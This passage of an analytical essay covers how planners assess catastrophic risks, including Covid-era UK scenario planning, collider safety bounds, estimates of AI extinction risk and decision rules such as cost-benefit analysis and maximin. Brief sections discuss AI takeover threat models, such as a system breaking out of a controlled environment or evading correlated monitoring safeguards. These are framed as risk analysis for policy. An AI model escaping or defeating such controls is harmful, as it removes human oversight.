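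Officials left all countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effectiveness was hard to predict. Planners then came to treat the illness and deaths as inevitable, and concentrated on coping with them instead of stopping the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, only "half" agreed, since a country also needs a plan for when everything else fails. The government's chief scientific adviser had pointed out in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent disasters.

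Planners had not considered measures such as lockdowns, so nobody had examined the harm those measures might do. British output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Hallett describes how such damage can spread, because a government that borrows to support people during a pandemic may later be unable to pay for the healthcare they need. Someone writing a scenario for an existential risk has the same reason to include the response, because it could add to the harm.

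Some witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning, gave a better defence. She said it was not reasonable to plan for everything, that the system relied on adapting its capabilities to events, and that her staff did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Hindsight also makes the missing scenario look more obvious than it was, since experts throughout the Western world had ranked influenza first. But planning for one more pandemic disease that spreads differently is much less work than planning for everything.

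The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends replacing single reasonable worst-case scenarios with a wider range of scenarios. Its chair, Heather Hallett, also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, so that they prepare for some unlikely events. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill said in evidence that the government had acted slowly in early 2020 because it was too focused on how likely the worst case was.

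The UK government announced a review of national resilience in response to the report. Officials had already added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022, and one scenario published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry does not specify how the disease spreads. UKHSA now has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. It still assesses hazards one at a time, except in one scenario that combines several seasonal hazards.

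### How extreme a climate scenario should be

Planners had given too little attention to severe pandemics other than influenza, while climate scientists disagree about whether their own field neglects extreme cases or dwells on them too much. In *Climate Endgame* (*PNAS*, 2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the question of whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction. They proposed studying how warming might cause mass deaths and set off conflict, political instability and financial crises that reinforce one another. They also argued that cutting emissions would not rule out extreme warming, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected and warming could release further greenhouse gases.

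Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They accepted that extreme cases deserve study, but objected that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Readers could easily mistake an extreme assumption for a forecast, and exaggerated danger can cause despair. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

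Both sides can be right because they largely address different parts of the scenario. Burgess and his co-authors object to the assumption, at the start of the scenario, that people will burn enormous amounts of coal. Kemp and his co-authors are most concerned with the end, where a given amount of warming affects states that are armed, indebted and short of food. Researchers could assume moderate emissions and still study how societies might break down. If they set every input to its worst value at once, they should say so. If five independent inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000.

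### Scenarios for AI

Writers of AI scenarios have even less information, because they cannot list all the ways advanced systems might cause harm. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, distinguish this gap from Knightian uncertainty, in which only the probabilities are missing. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones, as British planners did with SARS.

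Their model is an exercise for American insurers under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The insurers receive a description of a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description gives the wind speed and direction and names the districts where the fallout would land. The insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like this has happened in Atlanta, but the details are specific enough for the insurers to work out a figure.

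Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, over and over. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The aim is to move events out of the class that nobody has imagined and into the class that people have imagined but not yet seen. In the simplest insurance model, the total loss over a period is

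*X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ*

where *n* is the number of catastrophes and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An underwriter cannot say anything useful about *Z* without some idea of what could go wrong, and the writers supply that.

The proposal keeps the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This helps because a vivid story seems more believable as its author adds detail, even though each detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Someone who did not write the story is better placed to notice this. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. The proposal is less convincing for extinction than for large but survivable losses. Underwriters who misprice hurricane risk lose money and correct their prices, but nobody will ever collect on a policy against extinction, so separating the two jobs removes a bias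 but still leaves underwriters without that kind of evidence.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) have a more basic objection to how people write about AI catastrophes. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophic tipping point would arrive. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable number tied loss of control to the system becoming conscious or sentient. Few considered the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of the large technology companies, or what people and governments might do in the meantime. They recommend paying less attention to the maximum possible harm and more to how AI is built into society, since any future catastrophe would have to start from there.

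This is a fair criticism of a scenario that jumps from "the system becomes very intelligent" to "everyone dies". A proper account would say who connected the system to which machines, who profited from doing so, and who could have switched it off. But this is a reason for planners to write better worst-case scenarios rather than stop writing them. The review also excluded blogs, books and other work without peer review, which it acknowledges dominate the debate, so its findings are a better guide to the journals than to the strongest arguments for the risk.

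### Why officials rarely act on extreme scenarios

A careful scenario is of little use if the people who could act on it ignore it. Between late 2019 and 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic was beginning, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). Most doubted that existing institutions could handle a global catastrophe, and several expected reform only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior epidemiologist predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001, and that by then it would be too late.

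The interviewees blamed incentives more than disbelief. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget-holders see emergencies as unpredictable events outside normal business. International civil servants respond to member states' instructions, the daily news and rival agencies. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who only have time for the next thing. Another described asking a finance ministry for money for "preparedness" and having to explain what the word meant and what return the spending would bring.

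The language of catastrophe can make this worse. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders and strikes risk officials as "too far out", and suggested the term "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years they could raise the subject with a general without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams see a trade-off between familiar policy terms, which may help to persuade officials, and stronger language, which may be needed to win public support for changes that powerful states or companies would resist.

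Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people, found through personal contacts and their recommendations. This sample cannot represent policymakers in general, and they do not claim that it does, but the interviews suggest how to make a scenario more useful. Officials under pressure turned quickly from distant threats to problems they could solve by extending what they already did. One interviewee secured a significant sum for research on ethics by persuading a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, although the member of Congress had little interest in the subject. A scenario that names the points where people could stop the disaster gives officials something to do at each point and something to budget for, which a description of only the final catastrophe does not.

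## Bounding a probability that has no track record

A scenario can describe every step to a disaster without showing how likely the disaster is. For a hazard that has never occurred, analysts often cannot estimate the probability, but they may be able to set an upper bound, a figure they have grounds to think the probability does not exceed. People easily confuse a bound with an estimate, but an analyst who sets an upper bound of one in a million need not think the event is about that likely, and may even think it is impossible.

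The simplest bounds come from counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong. If the chance of disaster on each occasion is *p*, the chance that *n* occasions all pass without disaster is *(1 − p)^n*, or roughly *e^(−pn)* when *p* is small. This is 37 per cent when *p* is 1/*n*, so a clean record would be no surprise, and 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. Someone who wants to be 95 per cent confident can therefore rule out only values above 3/*n*. At that confidence, seventy years without an all-out nuclear war rule out a yearly chance above about 4 per cent, but a chance below that could still be very dangerous.

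An estimate that nobody can trace to a source is worth less than a bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives an example from the American atomic bomb project. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for a probability in the scientists' analysis. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton made the figure up "off the top of his head".

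### The collider safety reviews

In 1999 physicists had to answer public fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the Earth. They looked most closely at strangelets, hypothetical lumps of "strange matter", which has an unusual mix of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. A negatively charged strangelet could pull in and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out that this could happen only if strange matter were stable, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and they were negatively charged. Experts consider each of these four conditions unlikely.

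They also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have hit the Moon's iron-rich surface for about five billion years, causing about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If a lunar collision had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would consist of strange matter.

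The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made on the Moon would move fast and probably break up in the soil, while RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allow for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million, which leaves 10^22. If the chance of disaster per collision were above one in 10^22, they would expect the Moon to have been destroyed already. Multiplying that limit by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10^−11, or one in 50 billion, for the ten years.

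But this bound assumes that iron nuclei at the energy of an older, weaker accelerator are a good substitute for gold nuclei at RHIC's energy. Other assumptions give very different bounds. The last column below multiplies each bound by a world population of six billion.

| Lunar collisions that count as equivalent to RHIC's | Effective number of collisions | Bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths if the true risk equals the bound |
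|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10^22 | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10^17 | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | None | No limit |

The closest match to the experiment thus gives no bound. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space rather than with the Moon. Such a collision can leave a slow strangelet, which a newly forming star may sweep up. The star would then turn into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which led to a bound of 2 × 10^−8 for ten years of RHIC. This bound also fails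 if strangelets survive long enough to do damage in a laboratory but decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues accept that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions can defeat any bound of this kind, and they rely on the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets cannot form.

### How small is small enough?

The physicists had earlier been less careful. Dar and his co-authors called their bound "safe and stringent", and the first version of the Brookhaven review said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody had asked how small a bound on the probability of destroying the Earth needs to be. He proposed that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would still go ahead if the true risk equalled it.

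Kent answers by multiplying the bounds by the world's population to get expected deaths. The supernova bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. He argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. De Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called this multiplication "absurd", but road engineers do the same calculation.

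Kent then compares the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which cap the yearly chance of an event that would typically kill about five people at one in a million. Extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths per year if its yearly chance were about 10^−15. If the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years count as well, he reckons the limit falls to 10^−22.

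Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable risk does not justify an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year, for example, could not defend itself by saying that they would all have died eventually. He is more sympathetic to the objection that his standard ignores benefits, since basic research may one day save many lives. He says such benefits could make a risk worth taking but would not make it negligible.

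Kent's figures, such as 60,000 expected deaths, are the most that the bounds allow, and the true risk may be zero. He does not dispute the theoretical arguments, but he shows that the bounds were too weak to support the assurances that officials and newspapers based on them. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring language after he complained, but according to Kent the laboratory did not seek new approval. He recommends agreeing on an acceptable bound before anyone proposes an experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

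### Survival as evidence

The reviewers also considered vacuum decay, in which a violent collision shifts empty space into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. About 10^47 comparable natural collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, from which Jaffe and colleagues infer a bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the probability. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, object that nobody could have observed a different result, because observers always find that their own planet has survived, however often such catastrophes happen elsewhere. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude more generally that people who rely on historical frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that leave no observers.

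Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using the Earth's formation date. If decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which makes a rate above one catastrophe per billion years very unlikely. Natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, so the yearly risk from accelerators is below 10^−12. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the formation date is informative only if the catastrophe can also destroy a region before its planets form. This objection is fair for hostile space-colonising robots, which Tegmark and Bostrom include among their hazards, but vacuum decay can destroy a region that early. In the extended version of their paper, they apply the argument only to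 vacuum decay.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that there is any bias to correct. Suppose that the chance of extinction per century is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and that both seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 90 per cent at the lower rate and 0.1 per cent at the higher, so someone who finds that humanity has survived should favour the lower rate by about 900 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues would reply that any survivor sees ten centuries without extinction at either rate. Thomas answers that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, which includes the fact that humanity has lasted a thousand years. A net with six-inch holes catches only big fish, and its catch is no evidence about small ones because the size of the holes does not depend on which fish are in the pond. The number of generations that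 have lived, however, does depend on the extinction rate.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, so geologists can probably use the Earth's long record in the ordinary way. That record helps little with new technology, which has only a short history. If the yearly risk is constant, twenty years without a disaster rule out only risks above about 15 per cent a year, and the risk from a technology that is becoming more powerful is unlikely to be constant. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise say that their bound does not cover disasters that people can cause only after inventing the means.

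### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a very strong bound depends on the reasoning behind it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a collider disaster. Nobody is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert's figure is really the probability of disaster on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

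*P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)*

In one example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

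A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. Studies of medical journals suggest that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and editors retract only the worst papers. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the strangelet argument of Dar and his co-authors, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in the argument, far above the argument's bound on the risk. Scientists also sometimes choose the wrong model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the gap in its safety case.

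The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed matters most in the formula and is also the hardest number to defend. A flaw in the argument does not by itself make disaster likely. If that chance were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would fall from one in a million to one in a billion, the same as the figure in the report. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argue that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues agree that hardly anyone knows what value to use, but think that whoever wants a tiny one should argue for it. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and the collider's safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be tolerable.

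Scientists can lower the total probability by finding several arguments that do not share the same weak point. Mangano and a colleague did this when they addressed the fear that the collider would make black holes. They argued that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, which seems unlikely. If both arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments that each have a 1 per cent chance of failure would all fail one time in a million if they were independent, but more often if they relied on the same physics.

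### How likely is extinction from AI?

Nobody has derived a bound for advanced AI as physicists did for colliders, because there are no natural versions of the experiment. Data on present harms are a poor substitute, so estimates rest mostly on opinion. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

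The Forecasting Research Institute collected such opinions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, with the middle half of answers between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) put it at 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less. These figures are almost four years old and predate today's systems, so they are better evidence of how far careful people can disagree than of what experts now believe.

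*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, breaks the question into four ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes powerful enough, people ban it, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The chance of doom is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is about 6 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, each would need more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding, and Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, since adding a fifth independent way to survive would lower it again. The estimate also covers thousands of years and includes near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy, so it is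 not comparable with the tournament's.

A single figure can hide the disagreement. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of hundreds. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, although nobody thinks the true figure is 5 per cent.

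### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a theory, or by a good record of judgement. They argue that none of these works here. The industrial revolution and past animal extinctions are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines, and there is no theory of technological progress and politics comparable to the physics of asteroids.

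Track records also fail because they do not reveal when forecasters inflate very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than 1 per cent. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Yet a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can receive an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this asymmetry pushes estimates upwards, and that estimates are also higher because people worried about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. They conclude that a state must not restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates it cannot justify to them.

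Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, because readers understand words such as "negligible" in very different ways. She also thinks changes in a forecast over time are informative. In mid-December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 per cent. By 11 February they put it at 70 per cent, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that officials in every field have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large trials to draw on.

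Hickman's example does not fully answer the objection, because the Ukraine forecast could be checked within months and a good record on such questions may not carry over to extinction. But the scoring argument applies mainly to very small probabilities. By the same formula, several hundred forecasts would be enough to identify a forecaster who never went below 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their case is strongest against treating 3 per cent as a measurement to use directly in a cost-benefit calculation.

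### Modelling the path to harm

Risk modelling is an alternative to giving an unsupported estimate or none at all. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define it as writing out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity at each step. They criticise AI developers for publishing mostly capability scores. A high score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk model, but to estimate expected harm an analyst also needs to know who would use the system, against which targets, and what would stop them.

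They also warn against treating connected events as independent. Suppose that a dangerous system must get past two safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1 time in 10,000. If both depend on the same monitoring software, which fails 1 time in 200, they fail together at least 1 time in 200, or fifty times as often. Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They can then run the model thousands of times with different inputs to see how much the result changes.

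Touzet and colleagues studied five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements that rule out certain unacceptable events. They want the same combination for AI, but admit that engineers cannot yet give firm guarantees for systems whose inner workings they do not understand. Tests and incident reports can improve the estimates for the early steps towards extinction, such as whether a system can break out of a controlled environment, but estimates for the last steps still depend on judgement. Setting out the steps in a risk model shows where judgement was used, so critics can dispute it one step at a time.

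### What to write down

A single figure is appropriate where people have counted similar events, as with asteroid impacts. Where the only evidence is a theoretical argument or the fact that the event has not yet happened, a manager should record an upper bound, the assumptions it depends on, and a rough allowance for the chance that the argument is wrong. For AI or engineered pathogens, the entry should usually be a range, with its date, the outcome and period it covers, and the method used to estimate it. If even a range would be guesswork, the manager can leave the probability blank, which does not mean zero, and record the mechanism and the evidence that would make it more or less credible.

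How precise the estimate must be depends on the decision. In a comment in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher recommends setting the thresholds for action before estimating the risk. If a laboratory would install a safeguard at any risk above 1 in 10,000, and every defensible estimate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, it doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the laboratory needs a rule for deciding without a more precise estimate.

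## Choosing a decision rule

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options whose outcomes are uncertain. Some rules require no probabilities, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires one for every outcome, which makes it hard to use on hazards without a track record. With cautious figures, it still supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

### What cost-benefit analysis already supports

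Around 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated how much the United States should be willing to pay to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people. They used Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. An American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

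Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used at the time, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 79 per cent of that, or $510 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth more than it costs even without counting the benefit to future generations.

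The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the least secure input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. If the risk is 1.85 per cent per decade, the package has to remove only a thirtieth of it to be worth the money. If the risk is ten times smaller, as a sceptic might think, the package has to remove a third.

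Shulman and Thornley recommend this method even to people who care most about the distant future. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They also think it would achieve little more, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and measures partly duplicate one another. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting a thousand people, and such an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point of risk. If wastewater monitoring has already halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, the same research removes only a quarter of a percentage point. The main exception is refuges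 for rebuilding civilisation, which would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these up to the amount citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, surveys recent economic work on extinction in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He adds a survival term, *S*, to the usual formula for a society's welfare:

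*W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) S dt*

Here *u(c)* is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time *t*, *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future, and *E* is the expected value. *S* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression lowers *c* for some years, but extinction makes every later term zero. How much those later terms are worth depends heavily on *ρ*. At 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for more than eight billion lives in 500 years. Leigh thinks few people would accept that.

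Some results do not depend on the distant future. Leigh reports that Charles Jones's 2025 study of AI found that spending 1 per cent of GDP each year on reducing existential risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's baseline calibration for selfish citizens, the figure is above 8 per cent. For comparison, Jones puts the cost of limiting deaths during Covid-19 at about 4 per cent of GDP. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that under some assumptions people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. In a 2026 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, new technology raises risk directly but also provides more resources for protection, so faster growth is not always more dangerous. All these figures depend on the risk the modeller assumes and how much of it spending can remove.

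### An example for comparing rules

A hypothetical project shows how the rules differ. It would bring $500 billion in benefits but has a chance *p* of killing all eight billion people. At $1 million per life, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. Safeguards would cost $100 billion and reduce *p* by 90%. The government can allow the project without safeguards, require them, or ban the project.

In billions of dollars, the unguarded project has an expected value of 500 − 8,000,000*p*, the guarded project 400 − 800,000*p*, and a ban zero. The unguarded project is best if *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000, the guarded project is best between that and 50 in 100,000, and a ban is best above that. With the current American value of $14.2 million per life, both thresholds would be about fourteen times lower.

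| Expected value in billions of dollars | *p* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead unguarded | 492 | −300 | −7,500 |
| Go ahead with safeguards | 399 | 320 | −400 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) recommends breakeven analysis for what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people can defend a range of values but not probabilities within it. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it. Similarly, if every defensible estimate of *p* lies between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, safeguards are the best choice throughout the range.

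If *p* could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, each of the three options is best somewhere in that range. One old proposal, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the example supports him, because the result depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. If every value of *p* in the range is equally likely, the average is about 5 in 10,000, which is just where a ban becomes better than safeguards. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 1.4 in 10,000, and safeguards are clearly best.

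### Maximin

Maximin avoids this difficulty because it compares only each option's worst outcome and uses no probabilities. The project's worst outcome is extinction, with or without safeguards, and a ban's worst outcome is losing $500 billion in benefits. A planner who follows maximin therefore bans the project at any *p* above zero, even at one in a trillion, where the expected loss of life is valued at only $8,000.

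The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simpler case against using maximin everywhere. Suppose one option yields an outcome worth either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, although the second's best outcome is worth more than twice as much and its worst is only one unit lower. The choice makes sense only if the difference between 5 and 6 is especially important, for example because 5 is less than a person needs to survive.

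The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying, and the plane might crash. Someone who followed maximin would look only at the worst outcome, so they would take the dull job however safe the plane was, and would never cross a road. Harsanyi concluded that people should estimate the probabilities as well as they can and maximise expected value. Many economists make the same objection by saying that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion.

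Sunstein replies that this objection does not apply, because air passengers know roughly how often planes crash and maximin is meant for people who have no probabilities. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that anyone lacks probabilities, because everyone's choices reveal the odds they would accept. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities about strangers and mysterious noises from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this would not make the probabilities well founded. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer.

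Sunstein's reply defends maximin only under complete uncertainty, which he accepts is rare. Someone who knows only that *p* lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 still knows enough not to treat disaster as likely. He also objects that maximin can misallocate a limited budget. Suppose a society faces twenty hazards of unknown probability that could each be catastrophic, and twenty others that would be extremely bad and have up to a 90 per cent chance of happening. Under maximin, it spends first on the potentially catastrophic hazards. If each is expensive to remove, it may have nothing left for the others, even those very likely to happen.

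Maximin has a more basic problem when applied to existential risks, as Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. People can never reduce the chance of extinction to zero, since vacuum decay that began in a distant galaxy could already be on its way. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every option, so maximin can't distinguish safe options from dangerous ones. A planner who used it anyway would have to choose the option that is most enjoyable before the end, which Bostrom notes would mean that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

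In the invented project, maximin's choice depends on which disasters the planner counts. If the planner counts only disasters caused by the project, maximin selects a ban. If the planner also counts an unknown asteroid that could strike whatever the government decides, the worst outcome of every option is extinction, and these outcomes differ only in the money gained beforehand: nothing under a ban, $400 billion with safeguards, and $500 billion without them. Maximin then selects the unguarded project. A defender of maximin can exclude disasters that the decision does not affect, but this does not help if a ban is impossible, for instance because a rival country will carry out the project anyway. The planner can then choose only whether to pay for safeguards, and maximin selects the option without them.

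### Minimax regret

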